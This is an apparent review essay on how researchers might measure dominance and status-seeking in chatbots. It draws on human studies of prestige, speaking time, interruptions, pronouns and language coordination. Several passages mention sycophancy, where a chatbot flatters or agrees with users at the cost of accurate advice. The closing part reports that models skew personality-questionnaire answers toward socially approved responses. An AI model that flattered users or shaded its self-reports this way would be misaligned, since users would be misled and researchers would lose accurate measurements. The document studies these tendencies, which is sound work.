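# Measuring dominance and status-seeking in conversational language models

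## What counts as dominance or status-seeking in a conversation?

Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have long studied dominance and status-seeking in people. Dominance is gaining or keeping influence over another by force, pressure, intimidation or control of the interaction. Status is rank within a group, as the other members see it, and status-seeking is behaviour that aims at a higher rank. Researchers now look for the same behaviour in conversational language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these models on a vast amount of human writing, which includes put-downs, bullying and quarrels over who is in charge, and then train them to be helpful and polite. Researchers don't yet know how much of the behaviour learned in the first stage remains after the second. Few studies measure dominance in chatbots directly, and much of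 the evidence comes from related subjects such as flattery, rudeness and persuasion.

In everyday speech, "dominant" can describe a bully, a respected expert, a manager or somebody who just talks a lot. Researchers have to distinguish these meanings before they can measure dominance.

### Dominance, prestige, power and assertiveness

The most useful distinction, between prestige and dominance, comes from evolutionary psychology. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) starts from the fact that humans learn by copying. Learners benefit from staying close to a skilled person, and in return for access they defer to that person's judgement or wishes. Prestige is this kind of influence, which others grant freely because they respect someone's skill or knowledge. Dominance, which is older and which humans share with other primates, works through fear of what the dominant individual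 might do or withhold.

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes, dominance and prestige, work among adults. They put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers and asked them to rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each student made a private list, and then the group had twenty minutes to agree on a common one. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" (dominance) and "I respect and admire him/her" (prestige). The researchers measured each student's actual influence by how closely their private list matched the group's final list.

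Students with high ratings on either scale looked influential to their peers, with correlations of 0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.01), and liking correlated with prestige (0.73) but not with dominance (−0.06). On the measure of actual influence, both correlations were only 0.17. That measure is rough, because a student whose private list was average to begin with would also score well. The mean dominance rating was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the "fear" in these groups was probably closer to unease around a pushy stranger, and this mild end of the range is also the one that matters most for chatbots.

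Some psychologists doubt that coercion gains adults much status. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss surveyed people in a range of large societies and found that the power to harm others added little to a person's influence after accounting for the power to provide benefits. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, who are defending their own theory, reply in *Dominance in Humans* that the survey's wording and several of its translations brought prestige to mind, and that a reanalysis restores a role for dominance, though a smaller one than for prestige. The two sides disagree about whether dominance works, but neither denies that people try it, and a study of chatbots mostly needs only that weaker claim.

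The two strategies also sound different. According to Zeng and colleagues, people who pursue dominance grab conversational space, advertise their own importance and exaggerate their contributions. Prestigious speakers tend to be slightly self-deprecating, praise others and invite criticism.

Formal authority is distinct from dominance. A manager who can dismiss people has power over them even if she never raises her voice, and a bully can dominate a group of friends without holding any office. Cheng and colleagues treat power as control over resources, which a person either has or lacks, and dominance and prestige as things people do to gain rank. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, similarly distinguishes formal hierarchies, which have titles and organisational charts, from the informal ones that groups form within minutes of meeting.

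Assertiveness, or stating one's view plainly and confidently, is the quality observers most easily mistake for dominance. In the moon experiment, the students also rated one another as assertive, self-confident or timid. The combined score correlated at 0.69 with dominance and at 0.45 with prestige, so assertive talk is a poor guide to whether a speaker is using dominance or prestige to gain status. It also does not reliably raise status. Barkett cites work by Fragale in which assertive speakers gained status in groups that needed little coordination, while tentative speakers gained it in groups that needed a lot.

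### The interpersonal circumplex

Personality psychologists use "dominance" more loosely, for a tendency to be assertive, forceful and self-assured, with or without threats. They place it on the interpersonal circumplex, a circle with one axis running from dominant to submissive and the other from warm to cold. Any way of treating people is a blend of the two dimensions. Most questionnaires divide the circle into eight equal sectors, called octants.

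Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, built a questionnaire of 32 short statements, four per octant. Two formulas turn the octant scores into a position on the map:

dominance = 0.3 × Σ zᵢ sin θᵢ

warmth = 0.3 × Σ zᵢ cos θᵢ

Here zᵢ is a person's standardised score on octant i, and θᵢ is the angle of that octant, counted anticlockwise from pure warmth at 0°. "Do most of the talking" is in the octant at 90°, where the sine is 1 and the cosine 0, so it counts wholly toward dominance. "Contradict others" is at 135°, so it counts about 0.7 toward dominance and 0.7 against warmth. "Let others finish what they are saying" is at 270°, the submissive pole. Single octants have reliabilities of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, but the two axes reach 0.8 or more. We can therefore say that a person is dominant more confidently than we can say which dominant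 octant they belong in.

Chatbot replies can be placed on the same map. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a job application and asks how to improve it. Four invented replies would fall roughly as follows.

| Kind of reply | Example | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Bossy | "Delete the first paragraph. Then send me the rest." | Strongly dominant, neutral to cool (90° to 135°) |
| Condescending | "Most people learn at school not to open a letter like this." | Dominant and cold (about 135°) |
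| Confident | "I'd cut the first paragraph. Your second one makes the case better." | Dominant, fairly warm (45° to 90°) |
| Servile | "It's wonderful already, and I'm sorry if my ideas get in your way." | Submissive and warm (about 315°) |

Condescension is language that treats the listener as less able or less knowledgeable than the speaker, so it requires both high dominance and low warmth. The octant labels in *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) fit this placement: "confident" is high in dominance and moderately warm, "arrogant" is high in dominance and cold, and "accommodating" is low in dominance and warm.

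The vertical axis alone doesn't separate a confident reply from a bossy one, so a model that a test reports as "high in dominance" may only have given a clear answer. Clinicians also count excess at the opposite, submissive pole as a problem. *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?* gives an example from a widely used inventory: "I let other people take advantage of me too much."

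### Acts, roles and dispositions

The same words can look like a bid for rank in one situation and not in another. "No, that's wrong. Start again" looks like one when a man says it to a rival in a meeting with their boss, but not when a pharmacist says it to a patient who has just read back a dangerous dose, or when a violin teacher says it to a pupil.

Role explains only part of the difference. The pharmacist's job includes catching errors, and the teacher's includes giving instructions. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the same teacher may have dominance over some pupils, through control of rewards and punishments, and prestige with others who respect what the teacher knows.

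The listener's wishes also matter, since the pupil came to be corrected and the rival did not. Interpersonal theory, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, predicts that encounters go more smoothly when the two partners match in warmth but differ in dominance. A firm answer may be a relief to somebody who wants direction, but it will grate on somebody who wanted to think aloud.

An observer may not be able to tell whether a listener gave way because the speaker was convincing or because arguing had become unpleasant. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish attempted from actual dominance. In some earlier experiments, an actor talked dismissively to participants, who resisted, and the actor gained no influence. Cheng and colleagues read these as failed attempts, which cannot show what happens when dominance succeeds. For chatbots, failed attempts are still of interest because the user has been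 sneered at, even if they shrug it off.

An act is a single utterance, a role is the speaker's place in the exchange, and a disposition is a tendency to act a certain way across many partners and settings. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. Zeng and colleagues hold that dominance arises between people and is not a trait of an individual, even in humans, whose personalities are fairly stable. A screenshot of one rude reply shows an act, but showing that a model is domineering takes many conversations with different users and requests.

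### When the speaker is a language model

In text chat, the user and the model take strict turns, so the model cannot interrupt while the user is typing. Interruption is the most familiar way of seizing the floor (the right to speak at a given moment), and it is possible again in systems that talk aloud. A text model can still control the exchange through the length of its answers, by changing the topic, or by ending every reply with a question that sets the agenda.

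A program that only chats can't credibly make most threats either, because it can't physically hurt anyone or cut their salary. It can refuse, warn, shame or keep pressing, so dominance in a chatbot will mostly mean these milder tactics. A chatbot can gain prestige more easily. Zeng and colleagues note that displays of confidence can win people an undeserved reputation for skill, especially among strangers who have no good way to check. A person who asks a chatbot about an obscure tax rule is often in that position.

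Motive is harder to assess, because a person who seeks status wants something from it, such as money or attention, while a chatbot may have no stake in it. This is a serious obstacle for some definitions. *Construction and Validation of the Interpersonal Influence Tactics Circumplex (IIT-C) Scales* (2020), for example, defines interpersonal influence as conscious manoeuvring to get a desired response, so applying its definition to a language model requires first settling whether the model is conscious. Defining status-seeking as a pattern of behaviour avoids this problem. A model fits the pattern if it talks up its own expertise when rank is open to contest and stops when rank is fixed or irrelevant, as a status-seeker would. This definition leaves open whether the model wants status. Responding to a given rank, such as by being polite to a user who claims to be a professor, is not enough.

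Disposition needs more care with models than with people, because a short instruction can change where a model falls on the circumplex. *PsychAdapter*, a method for feeding personality scores into a language model, produces text for different sectors of the circumplex from the same opening words, "I like to". Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, want to use this in negotiation research by setting artificial negotiators to chosen levels of warmth and dominance. They expect such agents to keep to an assigned manner better than people do, but warn that visible dominance in an agent need not reflect anything like a human's stable disposition, and that results may change with the underlying model. Measuring how a model behaves by default, with no persona assigned, is separate from measuring how it can behave on request.

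### How a model learns to talk

That default comes from several stages of training. In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it tends to continue a quarrel if given the start of one.

Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations. Preference training comes next. People or other models pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate model to predict the scores. Unless the instructions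 for these comparisons mention dominance, the model becomes more or less dominant depending on what the raters happen to like.

To score thousands of replies, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes judges for the circumplex, which rate messages for dominance and warmth. In preliminary comparisons, scores for whole messages worked better than scores for single sentences, because the telling cues are spread unevenly through a message. Researchers also need to give the judge the user's request and the setting, because a reply such as "No, that's wrong" is hard to rate without them.

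Assistants could learn dominance from their training text. Barkett argues that models trained on human writing learn its patterns of rank along with its grammar, and may reproduce them. Some data includes dominance deliberately. Agrawal and colleagues, who filmed more than 4,000 hours of conversation for the development of virtual agents, hired actors to improvise behaviour such as bullying because it seldom occurs in a laboratory. Training on such material makes dominance possible but does not make it likely, because human dialogue in which someone gives orders usually also includes someone who takes them, and a base model learns both parts.

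An assistant can show dominance even though developers train it to serve. People come to it for advice, so it has to act as an expert who corrects errors, gives instructions and sometimes refuses, and any of these can come across as a put-down. Given its training, though, one would sooner expect it to err toward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice.

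## How do researchers measure dominance in human talk?

Researchers count things that tend to accompany dominance, such as words, interruptions, orders and pronouns, because a transcript doesn't show fear or respect directly. In an invented example, Anna, an architect, wants her client Ben to accept her plan for his kitchen. They take ten turns each, but Anna speaks 300 of the 400 words.

### Speaking time

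The simplest measure is a speaker's share of all the words or seconds of talk. Anna's share is 300/400, or 0.75. Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Time is On My Side*, define the imbalance of a two-person conversation as the share of whoever talks more:

imbalance = max(T₁, T₂) / (T₁ + T₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the two speakers' total talking times, so the value runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (a monologue). For larger groups, researchers use entropy or the Gini coefficient, according to *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025). Both measure how unevenly a group shares the talk, but not who talks most.

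The main evidence that dominant people talk more comes from Schmid Mast's (2002) meta-analysis, *Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time*, which compared two kinds of study. In studies of expressed dominance, researchers already know who is dominant, from a personality test or an assigned role, and check whether that person talks more. In studies of inferred dominance, observers judge who is dominant from how much each person talks. Speaking time correlated with dominance overall, but more strongly in the studies of inferred dominance, so people seem to overestimate how much talkativeness reflects dominance.

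The association between speaking time and dominance was also stronger for assigned roles than for personality, and it grew steadily with group size. Speaking time should therefore be least informative in conversations between two parties, which include most conversations with a chatbot. It can still reflect dominance in pairs. Rogers and Jones (1975), in *Effects of Dominance Tendencies on Floor Holding and Interruption Behavior*, paired 18 high scorers on a test of dominant personality with 18 low scorers and gave each pair fifteen minutes to solve a problem. The high scorers held the floor more. Pairing opposites made a difference easier to find than it would be in pairs formed by chance.

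People with more power sometimes talk less. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) analysed arguments before the US Supreme Court, where the lawyers talked more than the Justices who would decide their cases. On Wikipedia, however, editors wrote more after they gained authority.

Speaking time also doesn't show whether a person kept others from speaking or filled a silence. Zhang and her colleagues studied 1,594 video calls between American strangers who were told only to talk for 25 minutes. In the most balanced quarter of the calls, 31.8% of speakers gave the top score for enjoyment, compared with 25.3% in the least balanced quarter, and the quieter partner enjoyed the call less as the imbalance grew. But in written comments, some quiet partners said they had liked hearing the other person's stories, while others said they had little chance to speak. One talkative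 participant admitted to talking too much but felt that the other person had offered little in return.

A total hides the order of events too. Zhang and colleagues therefore slid a window of 150 seconds along each call in steps of 30 seconds, and checked whether either person had more than 60% of the talk in that window. Three patterns stood out:

| Pattern | Average imbalance of the whole call | Average enjoyment (top score 9) |
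|---|---|---|
| One person dominates throughout | 0.72 | 7.20 |
| Quick back-and-forth | 0.54 | 7.26 |
| The two take turns at dominating | 0.53 | 7.79 |

The strangers didn't mind one person talking for minutes at a time, as long as they got to do so too. This pattern may not have caused the enjoyment, since people who already like each other may tell longer stories. Still, calls with almost the same overall balance felt quite different to the people in them.

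### Interruptions

Researchers who count interruptions need a rule for when a speaker has finished. Many take it from a model of turn-taking that Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published in 1974. In this model, people build their turns from units such as words, clauses and sentences, and listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end. When the unit ends, the speaker may choose who talks next. If the speaker chooses nobody, anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may go on.

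In *Women's Place in Everyday Talk*, West and Zimmerman (1977) use the turn-taking model to separate overlaps from interruptions. An overlap is a slight mistiming, as when a listener comes in while the other person is drawing out a last syllable. If the listener comes in halfway through a clause, that is an interruption, which breaks the rules of turn-taking.

West and Zimmerman had first applied this rule in 1975, to 31 conversations, mostly from coffee shops and other public places in a university town. In the 20 conversations between people of the same sex, they found seven interruptions, split about evenly between the partners. In the 11 between a man and a woman, they found 48, and the men made 46 of them. They later found a similar pattern in a doctor's office, where parents made 12 of the 14 interruptions in conversations with their children. They concluded that interrupting is a way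 both to show dominance and to exercise it.

The finding that men made 46 of 48 interruptions became famous, but it came from an unusual sample. West and Zimmerman had chosen stretches of talk because they contained silences or simultaneous speech, and a single conversation supplied 13 of the interruptions. They warned against generalising from these numbers to conversation as a whole. In their later experiment with students who hadn't met before, men made 21 of 28 interruptions, which is a smaller majority.

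Tannen (1989), in *Interpreting Interruption in Conversation*, objects to the whole method. She argues that a coder can hear two people talking at once, but has to judge who had the right to speak before calling it an interruption. In one of West and Zimmerman's examples, a man breaks in to tell a woman to stop leafing through his notebook because she is spoiling its order. Many people would say he needn't wait for her to finish her sentence. People at dinner can also talk over someone to offer more salad without offending them.

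Much simultaneous talk is friendly. When Tannen's students taped casual conversations and counted the overlaps, they judged about 75% to be cooperative. This was a class exercise and the students were judging their own conversations, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. Tannen's detailed account of a long dinner is more convincing. She kept breaking in on two brothers with questions about their childhood television, and they talked over her, ignored the questions that didn't interest them, and enjoyed it. When she put similar eager questions to another guest, a sign-language interpreter, he hesitated and repeated himself. She wasn't trying to dominate anyone either time, but the interpreter had a different sense of how long to wait before speaking.

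Listeners also disagree about what it means to talk at the same time. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation* describes a linguist who played audio clips to American English speakers. Some took the overlap as a sign of engagement, and others found it rude.

Anderson and Leaper's *Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption* (1998) combined 43 studies of men and women to test how much the definition of interruption matters. Across all definitions, men interrupted more than women by 0.15 standard deviations, a negligible difference. In studies that counted only intrusive interruptions, where one speaker tries to take the turn away from another, the difference was 0.33. At that size, the average man interrupts more than about 63% of women. A broad definition also counts expressions of enthusiasm and "uh-huh", which weakens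 any signal of dominance.

Even studies that use the narrow definition test the theory only indirectly, because they use gender as a proxy for dominance. Rogers and Jones offer more direct evidence because they compared personalities. People who scored high on dominance attempted more interruptions, and there was some sign that they succeeded more often.

Rogers and Jones also divided each person's interruptions by the partner's speaking time, which is a sensible correction because a quiet partner offers few chances to interrupt. Suppose Anna interrupts Ben twice while he speaks 100 words, and Ben interrupts Anna three times while she speaks 300. Ben has the higher count, but Anna's rate is double his.

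### Relational control

A speaker can control a conversation without interrupting anyone, for example by telling the other person what to do. In 1975 the communication researchers Edna Rogers and Vincent Farace published a scheme for coding such moves. For each turn, the coder records who is speaking, the turn's grammatical form, and how it responds to the previous turn. The coder then uses this information to mark the turn as one-up if the speaker tries to take control, one-down if the speaker accepts or asks for the other person's control, or level if the speaker does neither.

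If Anna says "Put the sink under the window", her turn is one-up. If Ben replies "All right, if you think so", his turn is one-down. If he instead replies "That window faces north", his turn is level if he is only continuing the conversation, but one-up if he is rejecting her idea. The scheme's main strength is that it takes the previous turn into account, which a list of bossy words would not.

Later researchers separated a person's attempts at control from their success:

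attempts = one-up turns / all of the speaker's turns

success = one-up turns that get a one-down reply / all of the speaker's one-up turns

They call a high score for attempts "domineeringness" and a high score for success "dominance". Six of Anna's ten turns are one-up, so she scores 0.6 for attempts. Ben accepts three of those six, so she scores 0.5 for success. If Ben makes only two one-up moves in his ten turns, "Leave the old door" and "No tiles", and Anna accepts both, he scores 0.2 for attempts and 1.0 for success.

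Whether an attempt at dominance succeeds depends on the other person as much as on the speaker, and some researchers think a measure of dominance should reflect this. In *Automating Discovery of Dominance in Synchronous Computer-Mediated Communication*, Samuel, Holowczak and colleagues (2020) describe the interactionist view that there is no dominance unless somebody submits. They also cite experiments by Dunbar and colleagues in which people showed the most dominance when they thought that their power was nearly equal. People have little reason to try to dominate when they already have much more power, or when they have too little to expect to succeed. A very powerful person can therefore score low on attempts.

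One-up turns don't correlate well with personality scores either. In a doctoral dissertation on married couples, Ericson expected spouses who scored higher on a dominance scale to produce more one-up messages, but the data didn't support this. He thought it might be hard to predict how people will discuss a series of topics from how they fill out a form. By contrast, the personality test Rogers and Jones used did predict floor-holding. Either one-up coding measures something that the tests don't, or the effect is too weak to appear reliably.

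A larger problem for chatbots is that the codes record when one speaker directs another, but not whether the other wanted direction. If Ben asks Anna to walk him through lighting his new stove, most of what she says will be instructions. Her one-up score will be close to 1, and his compliant replies will make her look dominant.

### Topics and procedure

A speaker can also control a conversation by deciding what it is about. Researchers count the topics each person raises and how many of them the other takes up. If Anna raises four topics and Ben pursues two, her success rate is 0.5. If he raises two and she pursues both, his is 1.0. Deciding where a topic begins is difficult. When the talk drifts from sinks to plumbing to the cost of plumbers, one coder may see a single topic and another may see three.

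Counting a speaker's questions is not enough to measure dominance, because people at either end of a hierarchy ask them for different reasons. West and Zimmerman describe work by Pamela Fishman, who collected 52 hours of talk from three couples. The women asked almost three times as many questions as the men, and opened with "D'ya know what?" twice as often. Children use the same phrase with adults because the answer, "What?", gives them permission to speak. West and Zimmerman conclude that people with weak rights to the floor have to ask for it. But Supreme Court Justices also interrupt lawyers' presentations with questions, and the lawyers don't take these as requests for attention.

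In a group with a task, people control the topic by controlling procedure, such as who proposes a vote and when discussion stops. Samuel and his colleagues tried to detect this automatically. They used chat logs from seven groups of six students, who had to work out which of three suspects was guilty of a computer break-in. Each student had only some of the clues. Two of the researchers read all 1,283 comments and marked the ones that expressed dominance. They agreed on 90% of the comments (a kappa of 0.75, after allowing for chance).

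In a group of six, each person would on average make a sixth of the group's dominant comments. The researchers called a participant dominant if their share was more than one standard deviation above that average, which put the cutoff at about 29%. Eight of the 42 participants qualified. One group had no dominant member, four had one and two had two. Dominant members emerged even though the students were anonymous and none had a title or the full set of clues.

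Samuel and colleagues then used logistic regression to find which features of a comment predicted the dominance mark. Among features that a program can count, naming a suspect and mentioning the time left made the mark more likely, question marks made it less likely, and the number of words made no difference. Among features that people had to code by hand, calls for a vote and attempts to organise the discussion stood out. Each had a coefficient of about 2.4, which means it multiplied the odds of a dominance mark roughly tenfold.

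The link with naming suspects is partly circular, because the two readers had looked for people who kept pressing a particular verdict, which is hard to do without naming a suspect. The researchers also tested the models on the same comments they had used to build them, so nobody can tell how well the models would do in another group, let alone with another task. The findings about votes and deadlines are more useful because they suggest what to look for when there are no physical threats or loud voices.

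### Pronouns

People choose what orders to give and what topics to raise more or less deliberately, but few keep track of how often they say "I". *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz et al., 2014) found in five studies that people's use of pronouns varies with their rank. To measure this, researchers count a speaker's pronouns of one type, divide by the speaker's total words, and compare the result across speakers.

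The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* summarises research in which higher-ranking people used "I", "me" and "my" less than lower-ranking people and used "we", "us" and "you" more. The pattern held in real emails, for example between a student and a professor, and also when the researchers assigned the ranks themselves. The result with assigned ranks means that rank can change how people talk, and that the pattern isn't only due to certain kinds of people reaching high rank. The material also included letters between Iraqi soldiers, according to Reason's *Presidential History* (2024), so the effect isn't confined to American offices.

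Kacewicz's team explain the link between pronoun use and rank by saying that people of lower rank focus on themselves, while people of higher rank focus on others. If Anna says "I thought I might move the sink, if I can" and Ben says "You'll need a longer pipe", her "I" and his "you" suggest that he outranks her.

Pronoun use seems to indicate rank better than dominance. Samuel's group counted self-references in their chat logs because earlier researchers had treated frequent use of "I" as a sign of dominance, the opposite of what Kacewicz's results would suggest. They found no reliable link in either direction. A person can say "I" often because they feel unimportant or because they are boasting. "We" is also ambiguous, since "we need to finish this tonight" may come from a colleague offering to stay late or from a manager leaving the work to others.

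The task also affects pronoun counts. A patient describing symptoms to a doctor will say "I" often, whatever their rank, and so will a user asking a chatbot for advice. Pronouns are more useful when combined with other cues. In *Emoticons and Phrases*, Tchokni, Ó Séaghdha and Quercia (2014) used them with emoticons, sentiment and language complexity to predict which of two social media users was more powerful, and were right up to 71.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. However, their measures of power included follower counts, which are closer to measures of popularity.

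### Language coordination

People who talk together tend to pick up each other's function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. Language coordination is the degree to which one speaker does this in reply to another. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and his colleagues expected people with less power to do it more, though another theory holds that people of high status adapt their speech to be understood.

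They used eight classes of function words, 451 words in all. For speaker b replying to speaker a, and a word class m, coordination is

C(b, a) = P(b's reply contains m | a's turn contained m) − P(b's reply contains m)

The first term is how often b uses the class right after a has used it. The second is how often b uses it in all replies to a. Subtracting the second removes the effect of b's ordinary habits, so someone who often uses articles doesn't score higher for that alone.

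Ten turns are too few to estimate these probabilities, so suppose that Ben replies to Anna 40 times. Anna uses an article in 20 of her turns, and 14 of Ben's replies to those turns (70%) also contain an article. Six of his replies to her other 20 turns contain one. Altogether, 20 of his 40 replies (50%) contain an article. His coordination towards her is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

A little algebra shows what the number depends on. If p is the share of a's turns that contain the class, the formula is the same as

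C(b, a) = (1 − p) × [P(reply contains m after a turn with m) − P(reply contains m after a turn without m)]

For Ben this gives 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30), again 0.20. But if Anna used articles in 80% of her turns and Ben responded exactly as before, his score would drop to 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. Two scores can therefore differ because of how often the first speaker uses articles. If Anna used an article in every turn, Ben's score would be zero whatever he did, because there would be no turns without articles for comparison.

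The score is also zero if every reply contains the word class. This makes the measure hard to use on chatbots, because their answers often run to several paragraphs and almost any paragraph of English contains an article. Researchers would need to ask for short replies or count how often the words occur.

The researchers collected 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors discussing changes to pages. Some editors are administrators, who can delete pages and block other users. As predicted, people coordinated more towards administrators than towards ordinary editors. But administrators also coordinated more towards other people than ordinary editors did, the reverse of the prediction.

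Wikipedia chooses its administrators by public election, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after they gained authority. Future administrators already coordinated more than others before they were elected. In the discussions of their own candidacies, they also coordinated more than candidates who lost. The community seems to promote people who are good at adapting to others. Once in office, administrators coordinated less than they had before, and others coordinated more towards them. The largest shift came in the second month. Losing candidates coordinated more after their defeat.

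This before-and-after comparison is the strongest evidence for the measure, because personality doesn't usually change in two months. Comparing only administrators with ordinary editors would have misleadingly suggested that power makes people more accommodating.

In 50,389 exchanges from 204 Supreme Court cases, lawyers coordinated their language more towards Justices than Justices did towards lawyers, and more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other Justices. Lawyers also coordinated more towards Justices who would go on to vote against them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues attribute this to dependence, since a speaker needs more from someone they still have to win over. Justices who would vote against a lawyer coordinated less towards that lawyer than favourable Justices did, so their use of articles and prepositions gave a slight indication of how they would vote.

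Women lawyers coordinated more towards the Justices than men did, and the Justices coordinated more towards male lawyers than towards women. This pattern might reflect a difference in status or in how men and women talk, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

Coordination is a weak detector of power in a single pair of people. A classifier using it picked the higher-status person 57.7% of the time on Wikipedia and 70.4% of the time in court, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using all the words reached 99.5% in court, because lawyers say "Your Honor". But when the researchers trained the classifiers on one setting and tested them on the other, the all-words classifier did worse than guessing, while the coordination classifier scored 57.1% and 55.0%. Coordination therefore carries over to new settings only slightly, and it is better suited to comparing large groups than to judging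 one conversation. It also measures only who has power, and doesn't show whether that person threatened or pressed anyone.

### When the measures disagree

In the same example, suppose that "I", "me" and "my" make up 5% of Anna's words and 2% of Ben's. Suppose also that Anna uses articles in 90% of her replies to Ben when his turn contains one, and in 60% of all her replies to him. Her coordination towards him is then 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

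| Measure | Anna | Ben | Who seems to be on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words | 0.75 | 0.25 | Anna |
| Number of interruptions | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| Interruptions per 100 words of the other's talk | 2 | 1 | Anna |
| Attempts at control | 0.6 | 0.2 | Anna |
| Success of those attempts | 0.5 | 1.0 | Ben |
| Share of raised topics that the other takes up | 0.5 | 1.0 | Ben |
| "I", "me" and "my" | 5% | 2% | Ben |
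| Coordination towards the other | 0.30 | 0.20 | Ben |

All of these numbers are correct. Anna talks, instructs and pushes because she needs Ben's approval, while Ben can say little because he is paying. Anna scores high on measures of effort to control the conversation, whereas Ben's high scores come from measures of who adapts to whom. Averaging the eight rows would give a figure near the middle and hide this difference, which is the most interesting thing about the conversation.

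A chatbot's scores could easily differ across measures in the same way. One that writes long, directive answers but backs down at the first objection would score high on words and attempts and low on success. Readers would learn very little from a report that called it dominant or submissive without naming the measure. This also applies to experiments in which researchers give models a rank and then count their pronouns or measure their coordination.

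### Ratings by observers

Researchers also show people the conversation and ask who was dominant. Observers can consider tone, context and whether an instruction was welcome, which word counts don't measure. They fill in scales like those in the moon experiment or on the interpersonal circumplex. Researchers then check whether the observers agree with one another and with some outside standard, such as the speakers' ratings of themselves.

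Observers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which people judged strangers' narcissism from their email addresses alone. A single judge's ratings had a reliability of only 0.12, but the average of a dozen or so judges reached 0.62, because individual quirks cancel out. The correlation with the strangers' own narcissism scores was still only 0.09, so the judges' shared idea of what a narcissist's email address looks like was mostly wrong.

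People judge dominance better when they have more text. In two studies, Körner's team had 200 people describe themselves briefly in writing. Strangers, 105 in one study and 202 in the other, then rated the writers' sense of power, dominance and prestige. The strangers agreed well with one another and with the writers' own ratings on all three. People who felt powerful used fewer tentative words such as "maybe", and readers took the absence of such words as a sign of power. When judging power and prestige, readers relied on the same cues that actually distinguished the writers.

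However, these were self-descriptions, so there was nobody to dominate. Judges who read transcripts of conversations could pick out arrogant and calculating speakers, but only roughly, as their ratings correlated at 0.25 with the speakers' own. In another study that Körner and colleagues cite, judges who didn't know the people they were rating hardly agreed about who was dominant or prestigious. Fraternity members who knew one another did agree about power and status. Knowing the person or the setting may give judges much of the information that a transcript leaves out.

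Observers also can't reliably say which cues they used. Schmid Mast's comparison suggests that the amount of talk is one of them, and that observers give it too much weight. Ratings therefore aren't an independent check on word counts, since a reader may call a speaker dominant only because their answers are long. One remedy is to have observers compare replies of equal length.

Most tests of chatbots depend on this kind of judgement, whether they use people's ratings, collections of messages labelled as condescending, or an LLM judge. Korre and colleagues reviewed research up to 2025 and report that language models could label politeness and power reliably but had trouble with irony and humour. Newer models may have improved, but put-downs are often phrased as jokes, so it makes sense to compare an LLM judge with human raters on jokes and sarcasm before relying on its scores.

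## Can a personality questionnaire show whether a model is dominant?

Asking a model about itself is much faster than rating its conversations. Researchers usually send it a statement such as "I take charge" with a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and a program extracts the number from the reply. They repeat this for every statement, often several times because answers vary, and then average the numbers as they would for a person.

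### Which questionnaires concern dominance

Interpersonal adjective scales are the questionnaires most relevant to dominance. Respondents rate how well words such as "forceful", "self-assured" or "timid" describe them, and the ratings map onto the interpersonal circumplex, which has a sector labelled "Assured-Dominant". Neither of the two broadest surveys of models described below, which used 45 and seven questionnaires, included one of these scales.

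Researchers more often use the Big Five, which are broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Assertiveness is one part of extraversion. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes it as "Social dominance and leadership" and lists five other parts, including friendliness and cheerfulness. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which adapts the traits to chatbots, keeps only three parts of extraversion and defines assertiveness as whether a system behaves dominantly in an interaction.

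An extraversion score combines all these parts, so a cheerful model and a bossy one could get the same total. *PsychAdapter* treats the circumplex's two axes as extraversion and agreeableness turned by 22.5 degrees, so extraversion mixes dominance with warmth there too. To learn about dominance, researchers would need to report the assertiveness statements separately, but the studies below give only the total.

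Despite its name, the social dominance orientation scale is the least relevant. It measures a preference for inequality between groups. The current version, SDO7, has 16 statements on topics such as whether some groups should be kept in their place. It gives one score for "dominance", meaning support for some groups keeping others down, and one for "anti-egalitarianism", meaning opposition to making groups more equal. Neither score measures how a person talks. A bossy campaigner for equal rights would score low, and a model with a very low score might likewise lecture its users.

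### Socially desirable answers

People taking a personality test tend to skew their answers toward what others approve of. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models do this too. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A model can identify a personality test much more easily from twenty statements than from one.

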